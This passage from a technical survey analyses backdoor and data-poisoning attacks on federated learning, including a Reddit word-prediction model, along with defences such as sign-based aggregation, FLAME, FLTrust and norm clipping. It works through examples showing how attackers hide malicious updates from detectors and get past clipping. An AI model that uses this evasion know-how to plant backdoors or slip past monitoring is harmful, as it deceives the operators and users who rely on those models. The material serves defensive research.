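However, a patient attacker's clients have to take part often, which is far easier in a federation of hospitals than among phones. For a sense of scale, data poisoning on CIFAR-10 needed 20% of the clients. But many deployed models keep training for as long as they are in use, which gives a patient attacker more time. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes "backdoor leakage", in which a defence lets a little of the attack through in each round and the errors add up until the model has a backdoor.

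The change can be small because a backdoor adds only one exception to what a model already does, such as recognising cars or completing sentences. In the Reddit model, 94% of the weights represent individual words, and of these, a client changes only the ones for words in its own posts. Honest clients therefore rarely alter the weights connected with an unusual phrase.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can also train the model to evade it, by adding a penalty for whatever the detector would flag as abnormal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this evaded several kinds of detector, including one that compares the directions of each submitted model and the global model. The penalty does restrict the attacker. For some of the Reddit phrases, the backdoored model was almost identical to the global model, but for others the attack success rate stayed below 100% if the attacker kept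 the two models close.

Krum makes the attack easier because it selects one update instead of averaging, so attackers do not need to scale up their update. In a test with 1,000 clients in a round, honest updates were widely scattered, and a tiny share of attackers with updates close to the global model was enough to make Krum select one of theirs with high probability. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median prevents model replacement. They object that, without any attack, it reduced the accuracy of word prediction from 19.3% to 16.2%, on a task where models generally achieve at most about 20%.

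### Small honest gradients on a flat loss surface

The median prevents one extreme value from determining the result, but an attacker may not need an extreme value. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) explains why using the loss surface, which gives the model's error for every possible setting of its weights. Where the surface is steep, a small change in the weights makes ordinary predictions noticeably worse, and honest clients send large gradients that oppose the change. Honest clients' gradients are small where the surface is flat, because the same change barely affects ordinary predictions. Modern networks tend to have flat regions around good solutions, which makes the networks easier to train.

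Let γ be the largest gradient that any honest client has in some direction. Under plain averaging with equal datasets, one attacker among m clients is certain to decide the direction of the step if its own component is larger than

(m − 1) · γ.

With nine honest clients, the attacker needs a component above 4.5 if γ = 0.5, but only above 0.09 if γ = 0.01. In an update of length 1, a component of 0.09 makes up less than 1% of the squared length, so a server that examines the update as a whole is unlikely to detect it.

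Wang and colleagues compared one malicious update with one honest update in a network of 11.7 million weights. They kept the 1,000 largest values of the malicious update and replaced all the others with the honest client's values. The resulting update had a cosine similarity of 0.983 with the honest one, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. By their measurement, the replacement slowed the attack by less than 4%. A single pair of updates is weak evidence for how often this works, but it shows that two updates can be nearly identical overall and still differ in the few weights that matter to the attack.

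A backdoor on rare inputs has little effect on honest clients' loss, because a client's gradient opposes the attack only if the client holds a picture with the trigger and the correct label.

### How the median and FLTrust can fail

Updates with two components can illustrate both failures. The vertical component affects the main task. The loss surface is steep in this direction, and all clients send a value of roughly 1. The horizontal component lies in a flat direction of the loss surface, and negative values move the model towards the backdoor.

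Suppose five honest clients and two attackers take part. Random variation between batches of data is large compared with the small honest gradient, so some honest values have the wrong sign:

- honest clients, horizontal: 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, −0.01, −0.02
- attackers, horizontal: −0.05, −0.06

The honest average is 0.016, but the median of all seven values is −0.01. The trimmed mean is also negative, at about −0.003, if the server removes two values from each end. The median is 0.026 away from the honest average, which is a small distance for updates of length 1. An aggregation rule can therefore satisfy a guarantee that its result stays close to the honest average and still move the model towards the backdoor.

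FLTrust is a defence in which the server computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset. It gives each client's update the same length as the reference and a weight equal to its cosine similarity with it. Suppose the reference and one honest update are both (0.20, 0.98), and an attacker sends (−0.50, 0.87). The attacker agrees with the reference on the main task, so the cosine is about 0.75. The weighted average is

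[1 · (0.20, 0.98) + 0.75 · (−0.50, 0.87)] / 1.75 ≈ (−0.10, 0.93).

FLTrust has reduced the attacker's influence by a quarter, but the horizontal component still has the attacker's sign. Wang and colleagues show that such an attack is possible whenever the honest horizontal component is less than about 31% of the update's length.

One attacker for every honest client is an unusually hard case. For k identical honest clients and one attacker, the same geometry gives a limit of 1/(2k + 1), which is 1/9 of the length for four honest clients and 1/19 for nine. This is still a weak requirement in a large model, because with ten million weights, a typical single weight accounts for about 1/3,000 of an update's length. The attacker can therefore control some directions, but it does not follow that this control always produces a working backdoor.

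### Counting signs before averaging

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that ignores the size of the updates at first and checks how many clients agree on the direction. It treats each weight separately:

1. The server subtracts the number of negative values from the number of positive ones, or the reverse, and divides the difference by the number of clients.
2. If this score is not above a threshold τ, the weight stays as it is.
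3. If the score is above τ, the server applies the trimmed mean.

In the example with seven clients, three horizontal values are positive and four are negative. The score is 1/7, or about 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so this weight stays unchanged. All the vertical values are positive, so their score is 1 and the main task still makes progress. More than 60% of the clients must agree on the sign at τ = 0.2, and more than 80% at τ = 0.6. Trimming is necessary because the score ignores size, so one huge value could dominate a plain average even when nearly all clients agree.

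Wang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, Twitter sentiment analysis and phishing email detection, with 100 clients each. The attackers controlled 20% of the clients (10% for Twitter), took part throughout training and used backdoors on rare inputs. With 20 clients in a round, four of them malicious, trimming five values from each end can fail once noise flips the signs of two honest values. Adding a sign threshold of 0.2 raises that number to nine.

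The table shows main-task accuracy and ASR. Accuracy on phishing was 99.9% in every row.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Twitter accuracy | Twitter ASR | Phishing ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.9% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% | 99.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 54.1% | 92.3% | 72.7% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| FLTrust | 67.1% | 57.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% | 33.3% |
| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7% | 51.2% | 72.8% | 64.0% | 99.9% |
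| Sign threshold alone | 67.2% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Sign threshold and trimming | 67.7% | 0.1% | 68.7% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| No attack | 71.8% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The two halves of the rule together nearly eliminate the backdoor on two of the three tasks, but neither stops it alone. The attack was more successful under Multi-Krum than under plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and Twitter.

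Wang and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) falls by 61.6% on average, while accuracy falls by 1.2%. Both figures are roughly averages in percentage points over the three tasks, and the results vary widely between tasks. On Twitter, ASR falls by only 14 points and accuracy by 3.5. The researchers suspect that this is because sentiment depends on whole sentences, so clients share fewer simple features than they do with images.

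The loss of 1.2% also compares the rule with FedAvg under attack. The loss is larger when there is no attack. The rule then reached 68.5% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on Twitter, three to four points below the 71.8% and 73.1% in the last row of the table, which is presumably plain averaging. An operator takes this loss in every round, whether or not anyone attacks.

The rule also held up against an adaptive attack that enlarged the values the sign threshold let through. Combined with collusion between attackers, this attack raised the ASR to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on Twitter. When Wang and colleagues varied how skewed the CIFAR-10 data was, the ASR never exceeded 0.1%, but accuracy fell from 69.6% at α = 1.0 to 63.2% at α = 0.2. They give no figures for FedAvg at the same values, so it is unclear how much of that fall the rule caused.

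The proof assumes that attackers are a minority and that the server trims at least their share of the values from each end. It also assumes bounded heterogeneity, meaning that the models honest clients would reach by training alone lie within a distance δ of one another. The third assumption is that the attacker's preferred model lies outside the region spanned by the honest clients' models. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with five honest clients, but five points span so little of a space with millions of dimensions that almost any other model would satisfy the condition.

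The theorem's guarantee is weak for large models because it raises the chance of success for one weight to the power of the number of weights. Even if that chance were 99.9999%, the guaranteed chance for 11.7 million weights would be less than one in 100,000. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the rule than the theorem is.

### Honest clients with rare data

The sign count cannot distinguish a backdoor from an honest feature that few clients share. Suppose 20 hospitals take part and two treat a disease that the others never see. For a weight that helps recognise the disease, these two each send 0.5. The other 18 send small random values, nine positive and nine negative. The score is (11 − 9)/20 = 0.1, so the weight does not change. If the two hospitals were attackers, the server would receive the same numbers and still leave the weight unchanged. If a few more of the random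 values were positive, the weight would pass the threshold, but trimming five values from each end would still remove the two large ones.

Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy for rare groups, so how often this happens is unclear from their results. The older rules also drop such clients, and this particularly affects minority groups, according to work by Touat and colleagues described in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024). The harm may barely show in the model's average accuracy. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) found that as client data became less alike, models became more biased and easier to attack, and that both effects could be much stronger than the loss of accuracy.

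Freezing disputed weights can also slow training for everyone. *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (2022), which uses sign agreement to help models generalise rather than for security, found that a strict threshold blocks too many weights in each round. A related defence called robust learning rate reverses the updates to disputed weights, which can be worse than freezing them. Dao and colleagues measured 27.9% accuracy on FEMNIST with robust learning rate, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg.

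*Gradient Masked Averaging* proposes a softer version, which multiplies the change to a disputed weight by its agreement score instead of by zero. In the hospital example, a tenth of the change would remain, so the two hospitals would have some influence on the model. But if they were attackers, a tenth of their change would also reach the model in every round.

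## Detectors that compare updates: FLAME, DeepSight and FLTrust

The sign rule works on one weight at a time and keeps every client in the round. Most detectors instead accept or reject each client's update as a whole. FLAME compares the updates with one another and keeps the majority that agree in direction. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own data. DeepSight and FLDetector look for other signs of poisoning. All four have trouble with an honest client whose data nobody else holds.

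### FLAME, step by step

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, assume that any detector will miss some attackers, because an attacker controls both the direction and the length of an update. They therefore combine a detector with two other protections:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is one minus their cosine similarity, so 0 means the same direction.
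2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of updates and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME requires a cluster to contain at least m/2 + 1 of the m clients, so there can be only one. The server drops everyone outside it.
3. The server takes the median length S of all m updates, including those it has dropped, and shortens any remaining update that is longer than S.
4. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to every weight of the new global model. The noise has standard deviation σ = λ · S, with λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

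The constants ε and δ come from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result may depend on any single training example. Smaller values require more noise.

FLAME's majority cluster fixes a weakness of Auror, an earlier detector that always splits the updates into two groups and discards the smaller one. Auror therefore discards honest clients even when nobody attacks. An attacker can also fool it by having some malicious clients send random updates as decoys. The decoys form the smaller group, so the clients with the backdoor stay in the larger group with the honest ones. FLAME treats both decoys and conspicuous backdoors as outliers.

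Filtering and clipping also reduce the noise the server needs to add. In a test on traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone removed the backdoor only at σ = 0.10, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, σ = 0.01 was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%.

FLAME's main test used the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that penalises whatever a detector would flag. Without a defence, the attack's ASR was 100% on Reddit word prediction, 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the device traffic. FLAME reduced all three to zero and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of an unattacked model. Against two other attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME held ASR to 4.0% and 0.5%, but accuracy was 5.0 and 3.7 points lower than without a defence.

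### A rare client outside the cluster, two attackers inside

In a simple example, ten clients send updates with three components. The first improves the model on the classes that most clients hold, the second improves it on a class that only client H holds, and the third installs a backdoor. Clients A to G are honest and have ordinary data, but their updates still have small positive or negative second components because different classes share weights. The attackers, I and J, train on ordinary data plus some backdoor examples.

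| Client | Update | Cosine distance to client D |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.40, 0) | 0.07 |
| B | (1, −0.25, 0) | 0.03 |
| C | (1, −0.10, 0) | 0.005 |
| D | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| E | (1, 0.10, 0) | 0.005 |
| F | (1, 0.20, 0) | 0.02 |
| G | (1, 0.40, 0) | 0.07 |
| H, honest, rare class | (0.3, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| I and J, attackers | (1, 0, 0.08) | 0.003 |

A cluster needs at least six clients, and the densest group of six is C, D, E, F and both attackers. Client H is 0.38 from its nearest neighbour, G, so any sensible cluster would exclude it.

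If the server keeps those six, the attackers' share of the average rises from 20% to 33%, and the backdoor component rises from 0.016 to 0.027. The rare-class component falls from 0.095 to 0.033. If the cluster instead includes everyone except H, the rare-class component drops slightly below zero. The attackers' updates are a little shorter than the median, so clipping leaves them unchanged and only the noise still protects the model.

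Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues got a similar result in one of their own tests. They gave 80 malicious clients out of 200 varying amounts of backdoor data, from 5% to 20%, so that the malicious updates filled the gap between the honest cluster and the more obvious attackers. With filtering alone, the server dropped only honest clients, and just 33% of the clients it kept were honest. These figures imply that the filter kept all 80 attackers and about 40 of the 120 honest clients. The ASR was 100%. Adding clipping and noise reduced it to zero, although the filter still missed nearly all the attackers.

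The filter also drops many honest clients when it does catch attackers. The paper reports a "true positive rate" of 22.2% for Reddit and 23.8% for CIFAR-10, but defines it as the share of dropped clients that were malicious, which is usually called precision. So more than three quarters of the dropped clients were honest. At the Reddit precision, a filter that caught all ten attackers in a round would drop 45 clients, 35 of them honest.

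*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured FLAME's false positive rate with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet α of 0.5. The rate was between 31% and 32% on all four of the paper's image datasets, which ranged from simple digits to photographs in 100 classes. At that rate, FLAME rejects about five of the 16 honest clients. Removing them and the four attackers leaves 11, the smallest cluster FLAME allows for 20 clients. The false positives therefore probably come more from this minimum cluster size than from the difficulty of the data, and an operator would have to expect them in rounds without an attack too.

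### What the model loses with a dropped client

Suppose the model classifies 90% of ordinary images correctly but none of the images in H's class, because H's updates never reach the model. If that class makes up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy is 89.1%, compared with 90% if the model handled the rare class as well as the others. But if 80% of H's own images belong to the class, the model classifies only 18% of H's images correctly. H has done as much training as everyone else and receives a model that is nearly useless to it. A hospital in this position might do better with a model trained only on its own records.

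FLAME drops H's update every round because H's data stay unusual. It uses no information from earlier rounds, so it cannot flag H's repeated exclusion for investigation. More clients like H would not necessarily help. If 50 phones in a round of 1,000 belong to speakers of one dialect, their updates may form a dense cluster, but FLAME accepts only a cluster with more than half of the clients.

In one experiment, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues increased the skew of CIFAR-10 until each client held a single class. The filter no longer detected the malicious updates, yet the attack success rate stayed at zero and accuracy fell only from 91.9% at moderate skew to 91.0%. This supports the claim that clipping and noise can make up for a failed filter. But they measured it in a round close to convergence, when the model had already learned all ten classes, so the experiment gives little evidence about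 what happens when the filter excludes a client throughout training.

### Why a different threshold does not solve the problem

Many detectors give each client a suspicion score and drop those above a threshold. In the example with ten clients, the score could be the distance to D. A threshold of 0.002 removes both attackers but also every honest client except D. A threshold of 0.8 keeps H and the attackers. No threshold keeps H and removes the attackers, because H is farther from D than the attackers are.

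In a larger federation, the scores of honest and malicious clients usually overlap partly. Suppose the attackers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while honest scores have mean 0. The standard deviation of the honest scores is 1 if clients hold similar data and 2 if their data differ.

| Threshold | Honest clients dropped, similar data | Honest clients dropped, unequal data | Attackers missed |
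|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| 1.6 | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 2.3 | 1% | 12% | 62% |
| 3.3 | under 0.1% | 5% | 90% |

An operator who accepts a false positive rate of about 5% misses a third of the attackers when clients are similar and nine in ten when they are not. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a score on which honest and malicious clients overlap less.

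Abacha and colleagues found that existing detectors can flag honest clients or miss attackers. On CIFAR-10, under a plain backdoor attack, a clustering detector called Snowball caught all the attackers but flagged 87.6% of honest clients. FLShield, which tests updates on data held by trusted participants, flagged only 9.3% of honest clients but caught just 12.5% of the attackers.

### Looking for other signs of poisoning

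DeepSight looks for poisoning in the behaviour of a model's output layer, which has a separate set of weights for each class. A client that trains heavily on examples with one target label mostly changes the weights for that label. This pattern is a more specific sign of a backdoor than an update in an unusual direction. But an honest client that holds only one class would be expected to produce it too, so taken alone it would also be evidence against H.

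FLDetector checks whether each client's updates are consistent across rounds. An honest client's updates should change gradually as the global model changes, so the server can predict them from earlier ones and flag a client whose updates keep deviating from the prediction. H could pass this test because its updates are unusual in the same way every time. The test needs clients that return often, so it suits ten hospitals far better than phones that take part once. An honest client could also fail it if its data changed suddenly, perhaps because a hospital bought a new scanner.

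Abacha and colleagues' detector, FedSurrogate, selects the five layers in which the clients' updates disagree most in each round and searches for a majority cluster using only those layers. It then uses a second score, which builds up over rounds, to expel suspicious clients from the cluster and readmit some that the first step rejected. The paper describes high values of this score as a sign of honesty, but the algorithm expels clients with high values.

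The server keeps clients that remain under suspicion, but replaces their five disputed layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3. Readmitted clients get a weight of 0.7.

In the FedSurrogate paper's tests, all 20 clients took part in every round. The method flagged between 1.1% and 9.1% of the honest clients and kept the ASR at or below about 2%. The table shows its accuracy on the two harder datasets, averaged over three attacks.

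| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| FLAME | 83.3% | 56.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7% | 66.7% |

FLAME loses 6.8 and 13.0 points compared with FedAvg, while FedSurrogate loses 2.4 and 3.1. The improvement comes with little loss of detection. When Abacha and colleagues varied the threshold for readmission on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell from 24.7% to 3.7%, and at 3.7% the detector still caught 99.8% of attackers. In the main results on the same dataset, the false positive rate was between 5.2% and 9.1%. Evidently, moving a threshold can have little effect on detection if the score separates attackers from honest clients well.

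A client like H might still be harmed. The server selects the layers in which clients disagree, and H's rare class may be one reason they disagree. If H stays under suspicion, the server overwrites the layers in which H differs from the others. An α of 0.5 also produces only moderate skew, so few clients hold a class that no other client has.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the differences between honest clients before the server compares them. Their method, FedDAB, adds a term to each client's training objective that rewards the client's model for representing an input similarly to the global model and penalises it for staying close to its own previous version. Honest updates should then agree more in direction and length. The server checks each update's average cosine similarity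 with the others and the signs of its largest weights, partly over several rounds, and drops outliers.

Zhang and colleagues report that FedDAB outperforms existing defences on unequal data. Attackers do not have to use the modified objective, so the method relies on honest clients becoming more alike while the attackers do not. The objective could also reduce what the global model learns from H, because it draws H towards that model.

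### FLTrust and the server's own data

The detectors so far have to infer normal behaviour from clients, any of whom may be malicious. In FLTrust, the server has its reference update Δ₀ instead, which it obtains by training the global model on a small clean "root dataset" in each round. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use 100 examples by default. Each client gets the weight

wᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)),

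and the server changes the global model in the direction of

Σ wᵢ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Multiplying each update by ‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖ gives it the same length as the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling its update. A client whose update is at right angles to the reference, or points away from it, gets a weight of zero.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, a scaled backdoor update succeeded every time against FedAvg and 96% of the time against the median, but only 2% of the time against FLTrust. On MNIST, FLTrust kept the attack success rate near zero even when 95% of the clients were malicious. Without an attack, FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 was 18%, compared with 16% for FedAvg and 25% for the median.

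These results are weaker evidence that FLTrust stops careful backdoor attackers. The backdoor attack multiplied its updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's length rule cancels that scaling. Cao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, but it was meant to reduce general accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker who stays close to the reference in most directions can still control a few flat ones.

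The earlier example with ten clients shows how much the weights depend on the root dataset. If the root dataset has the same mixture of classes as the honest clients' combined data, the reference points roughly in the direction (1, 0.13, 0). Each attacker then gets a weight of 0.99, and H gets 0.41. If the root dataset contains no example of the rare class, the reference might be (1, −0.3, 0). H's weight is then exactly zero, while each attacker still gets 0.95.

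So the root dataset has to be representative as well as clean. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more and more of its 100 examples from a single class. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, FLTrust's error was 18% when 40 examples came from that class, 21% at 60, and 90% at 80, which is no better than guessing. Under the adaptive attack, the error was already 27% at 40 and 68% at 60. FLTrust therefore tolerates a fair amount of bias, although these tests did not leave out a rare class.

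FLTrust's proof requires stricter conditions than its experiments used. The root dataset and every client's data must come from the same distribution. The proof also covers only a single local training step on a loss with one lowest point, which neural network losses do not have. The error it allows grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of weights and |D₀| is the number of root examples. For a million weights and 100 examples, this factor is 100, so the guarantee is weak for a large network.

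Federated learning exists largely because servers cannot collect representative data, but for some tasks 100 examples are easy to get. A company can pay people to label digits, and Cao and colleagues note that Google has its employees type on Gboard to obtain such data. Employees probably do not write like the full range of Gboard's users, so this could disadvantage speakers of rarer dialects. A group of hospitals could agree on a shared set of checked records for common conditions, but it would struggle to do so for a disease that only one member treats. FLTrust is most reasonable where the operator knows what the task should look like and needs the clients mainly to supply more data. The root data cannot replace the clients' data. On MNIST, a model trained only on the 100 root examples had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

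### Trust scores on network traffic

Network intrusion detection is a plausible setting for FLTrust, since a security company may hold some checked traffic records. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested FLTrust on three public intrusion detection datasets. Ten clients, up to two of them malicious in the standard setting, trained a small neural network to tell harmless traffic from various attacks. The backdoor made the model classify an attack as harmless when the attacker added a fixed amount to some of the traffic measurements.

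They took several precautions that earlier tests often lacked. The server's root dataset, with at least 1,024 records, did not overlap with the clients' data. They ran each configuration with six random seeds and tested the differences for statistical significance. One of their attackers knew the defence and trained its model to behave like the global model on clean data.

Tusar and Sazid compared FLTrust with their own rule, RepGuard, which scores each client by its model's last-hidden-layer features, outputs and accuracy on the root data. The server keeps only the best-scoring clients. If it expects two attackers among ten clients, it keeps six, so it drops at least two honest clients in every round. The table gives the ASR on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with a trigger of moderate size.

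| Rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

At α = 0.1, RepGuard's advantage over FLTrust is large but uncertain. Its results had a standard deviation of 31 points across seeds, and the two significance tests gave p = 0.008 and p = 0.06. With only three seeds, the ASR was 36% instead of 48%. Surprisingly, RepGuard did worst at α = 10, where clients' data is most alike, so unequal data cannot be the only reason these defences fail.

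The size of the trigger mattered more. With a small trigger of 0.5, the ASR was 40% without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. From a size of 2 upwards, it was close to 100% for all three. With a trigger of 5, the ASR in the main test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was between 93% and 97% for every defence, about the same as for FedAvg. Results were similar on a second dataset, NF-ToN-IoT, but on the third, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the defences reduced the ASR from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. Tusar and Sazid argue that trust scores still make an attack harder because the attacker has to use a larger trigger, which is easier to notice in the traffic itself.

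Trust scores also helped with ordinary accuracy. In the main test, the malicious clients planted a backdoor and also reversed the signs of their updates. Under this attack, macro-F1, which counts rare and common classes equally, was 0.30 for FedAvg, 0.63 for FLTrust and 0.68 for RepGuard. The attacker who knew the defence did no better than the standard attacker, although Tusar and Sazid acknowledge that more recent attacks are stronger.

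In a final comparison, they gave RepGuard the attacker's exact trigger so that the server could test each client's model for the backdoor directly. This lowered the ASR from 49% to 12%. They conclude that earlier near-zero ASRs for this family of defences depended on knowing the trigger. That explanation does not fit FLTrust, which kept the ASR to at most 3% on six datasets in its original tests without using the trigger. FLTrust more likely did well because the backdoor attack in those tests relied on greatly enlarged updates, which FLTrust scales down before averaging them.

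## Norm clipping and noise: a cheap defence and the dispute over whether it is enough

Norm clipping stops attackers from scaling up their updates and, unlike FLTrust, needs no trusted dataset. The server shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length, then averages all the updates as usual, often adding a little random noise to the result. It does not try to identify malicious clients, so it never wrongly excludes an honest one. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether this is enough against backdoors, mainly because they make different assumptions about how many clients an attacker controls and whether honest clients hold inputs with the trigger.

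### How far clipped updates can move the model

For a cap c, the server replaces each update Δᵢ by

Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖ / c),

where ‖Δᵢ‖ is the length of the update. Updates shorter than c stay as they are, and longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length c. At c = 3, the server divides an update of length 30 by ten. An honest client with unusual data and an update of length 6 keeps half its influence, while FLAME might drop it altogether. Clipping is also cheap, because the server reads each update once instead of comparing all pairs.

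In a round with m equally weighted clients, one client can move the global model by at most η · c/m, and f malicious clients together by at most f times as much. With η = 1, c = 3 and m = 30, that is 0.1 for one attacker and 0.2 for two. If attackers send a share p of all updates over T rounds, they can move the model by at most

η · c · p · T.

The number of clients per round cancels out, because in larger rounds each client has less influence but more attackers take part. In this example, one attacker in every round could move the model by up to 100 over 1,000 rounds. Clipping therefore prevents an attacker from replacing the model in one round, but not from shifting it gradually. As before, a gradual attack is limited mainly by honest clients' training. If they undo a share u of the accumulated shift in each round, the shift levels off at an average of no more than about η · c · p/u.

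Noise with standard deviation σ per round adds up over T rounds to a typical size of σ√T in any one direction, while an attacker's constant push in that direction grows in proportion to T. At σ = 0.025, the noise reaches about 0.25 after 100 rounds, while an attacker who moves the model by 0.1 each round moves it by 10. Noise of this size cannot cancel a persistent push, but it can disturb a backdoor that depends on small, precise changes to many weights, while honest clients keep repairing the damage the noise does to the main task.

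### The case that clipping is enough

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested norm clipping and noise on handwritten digits from EMNIST. The clients were 3,383 writers with about 100 images each, and the server sampled 30 per round. The attackers wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 chosen writers as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled images of the kind under attack. They also assumed that the attacker knows the cap on update norms and trains a backdoored model whose update stays within it.

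They compared attackers who made up 3.3% of the clients with attackers who made up 0.33%, which corresponds to one attacker every round and one every ten rounds. Even without a defence, the attack was much less successful when the share was below 1%. It made little difference whether attackers appeared at fixed intervals or at random.

The main test of clipping used the harder case, with an attacker in every round. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Capping the norm at 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A cap of 5 did not stop it, but adding noise as well helped. The amount of noise is unclear, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance and the figure gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16, more than six times the value in the figure.

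Choosing the cap is difficult in practice. A cap of 3 let the attacker move the model by 0.1 per round and a cap of 5 by 0.17, and only the smaller cap worked. Operators cannot measure the ASR of an unknown backdoor, so they cannot tell whether a cap is small enough. Sun and colleagues do not explain how to choose the cap or the noise. Operators also cannot easily copy a cap from another paper, because the length of honest updates depends on the model and on how long clients train. *DOPA* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack by a single client, uses smaller caps of 1.0 and 0.1.

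### Backdoors on inputs that honest clients seldom hold

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* with what they call edge-case backdoors. These target inputs that the model would normally handle correctly but that almost never occur in the training or test data. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them as trucks. For EMNIST, they took 7s from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and labelled them as 1s. For a sentiment task, they labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

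They tested two main kinds of attacker:

- A data-poisoning attacker only changes the client's training data, mixing rare inputs with ordinary ones. Too few rare inputs made the attack weak, and so did using nothing else.
- A model-poisoning attacker also controls the training. After some training steps, it moves the local model back to within a fixed distance of the global model, so that the update stays below the cap. It can then scale up the update as far as the cap allows.

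With one attacker in every ten rounds and a carefully chosen distance, the model-poisoning attack got past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median. Data poisoning alone got past clipping and the geometric-median rule. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped data poisoning because the norms of its updates were too large, but Krum again helped the model-poisoning attacker by selecting the malicious update.

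Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also gave honest clients some of the rare inputs, correctly labelled. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the attacker's share of these inputs fell from 100% to 50% and then to 10%, though it was still fairly strong at 50%.

Their theory gives a reason why a backdoor might fit under a small cap. Suppose an attacker could make a network misclassify N chosen inputs by changing each of them by at most a small amount ε. Then, under certain conditions, a change to the weights of one layer has the same effect on the unaltered inputs and leaves the output for all other examples as it was. The length of this change is at most

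ε · √N / ρ,

where ρ measures how distinct the examples are from one another inside that layer. The conditions are strict, however. The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples in total, which would mean 50,000 units for the CIFAR-10 training set. The experiments are better evidence that such backdoors fit under a cap.

### How many phones an attacker can control

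In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that most research assumes far too many attackers. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The researchers consider it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients when only poisoning data, and at most 0.01% when manipulating updates, which requires breaking into the device.

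For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of $25 each. The attacker would also have to evade Android's malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that criminals with so many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a higher share, but could probably control the server too.

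They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. When attackers made up at most 1% of clients, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with clipping on all three datasets, about the same as with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers, accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and not at all with the other two rules.

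But all of these attacks were untargeted. They aimed to lower general accuracy, which requires changing the model's output on many inputs that honest clients hold and keep training on. Honest clients' training does much less to undo a backdoor on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, citing *Attack of the Tails*. Their results therefore support clipping as a defence against untargeted attacks. For backdoors, their main contribution to the dispute is their estimate of how many clients an attacker can control.

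That estimate applies to phones. One malicious hospital among ten is 10% of the federation, and with a cap of 3 it can move the model by 0.3 in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider such an attack unlikely, because institutions are bound by contracts and maintain their software professionally.

### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

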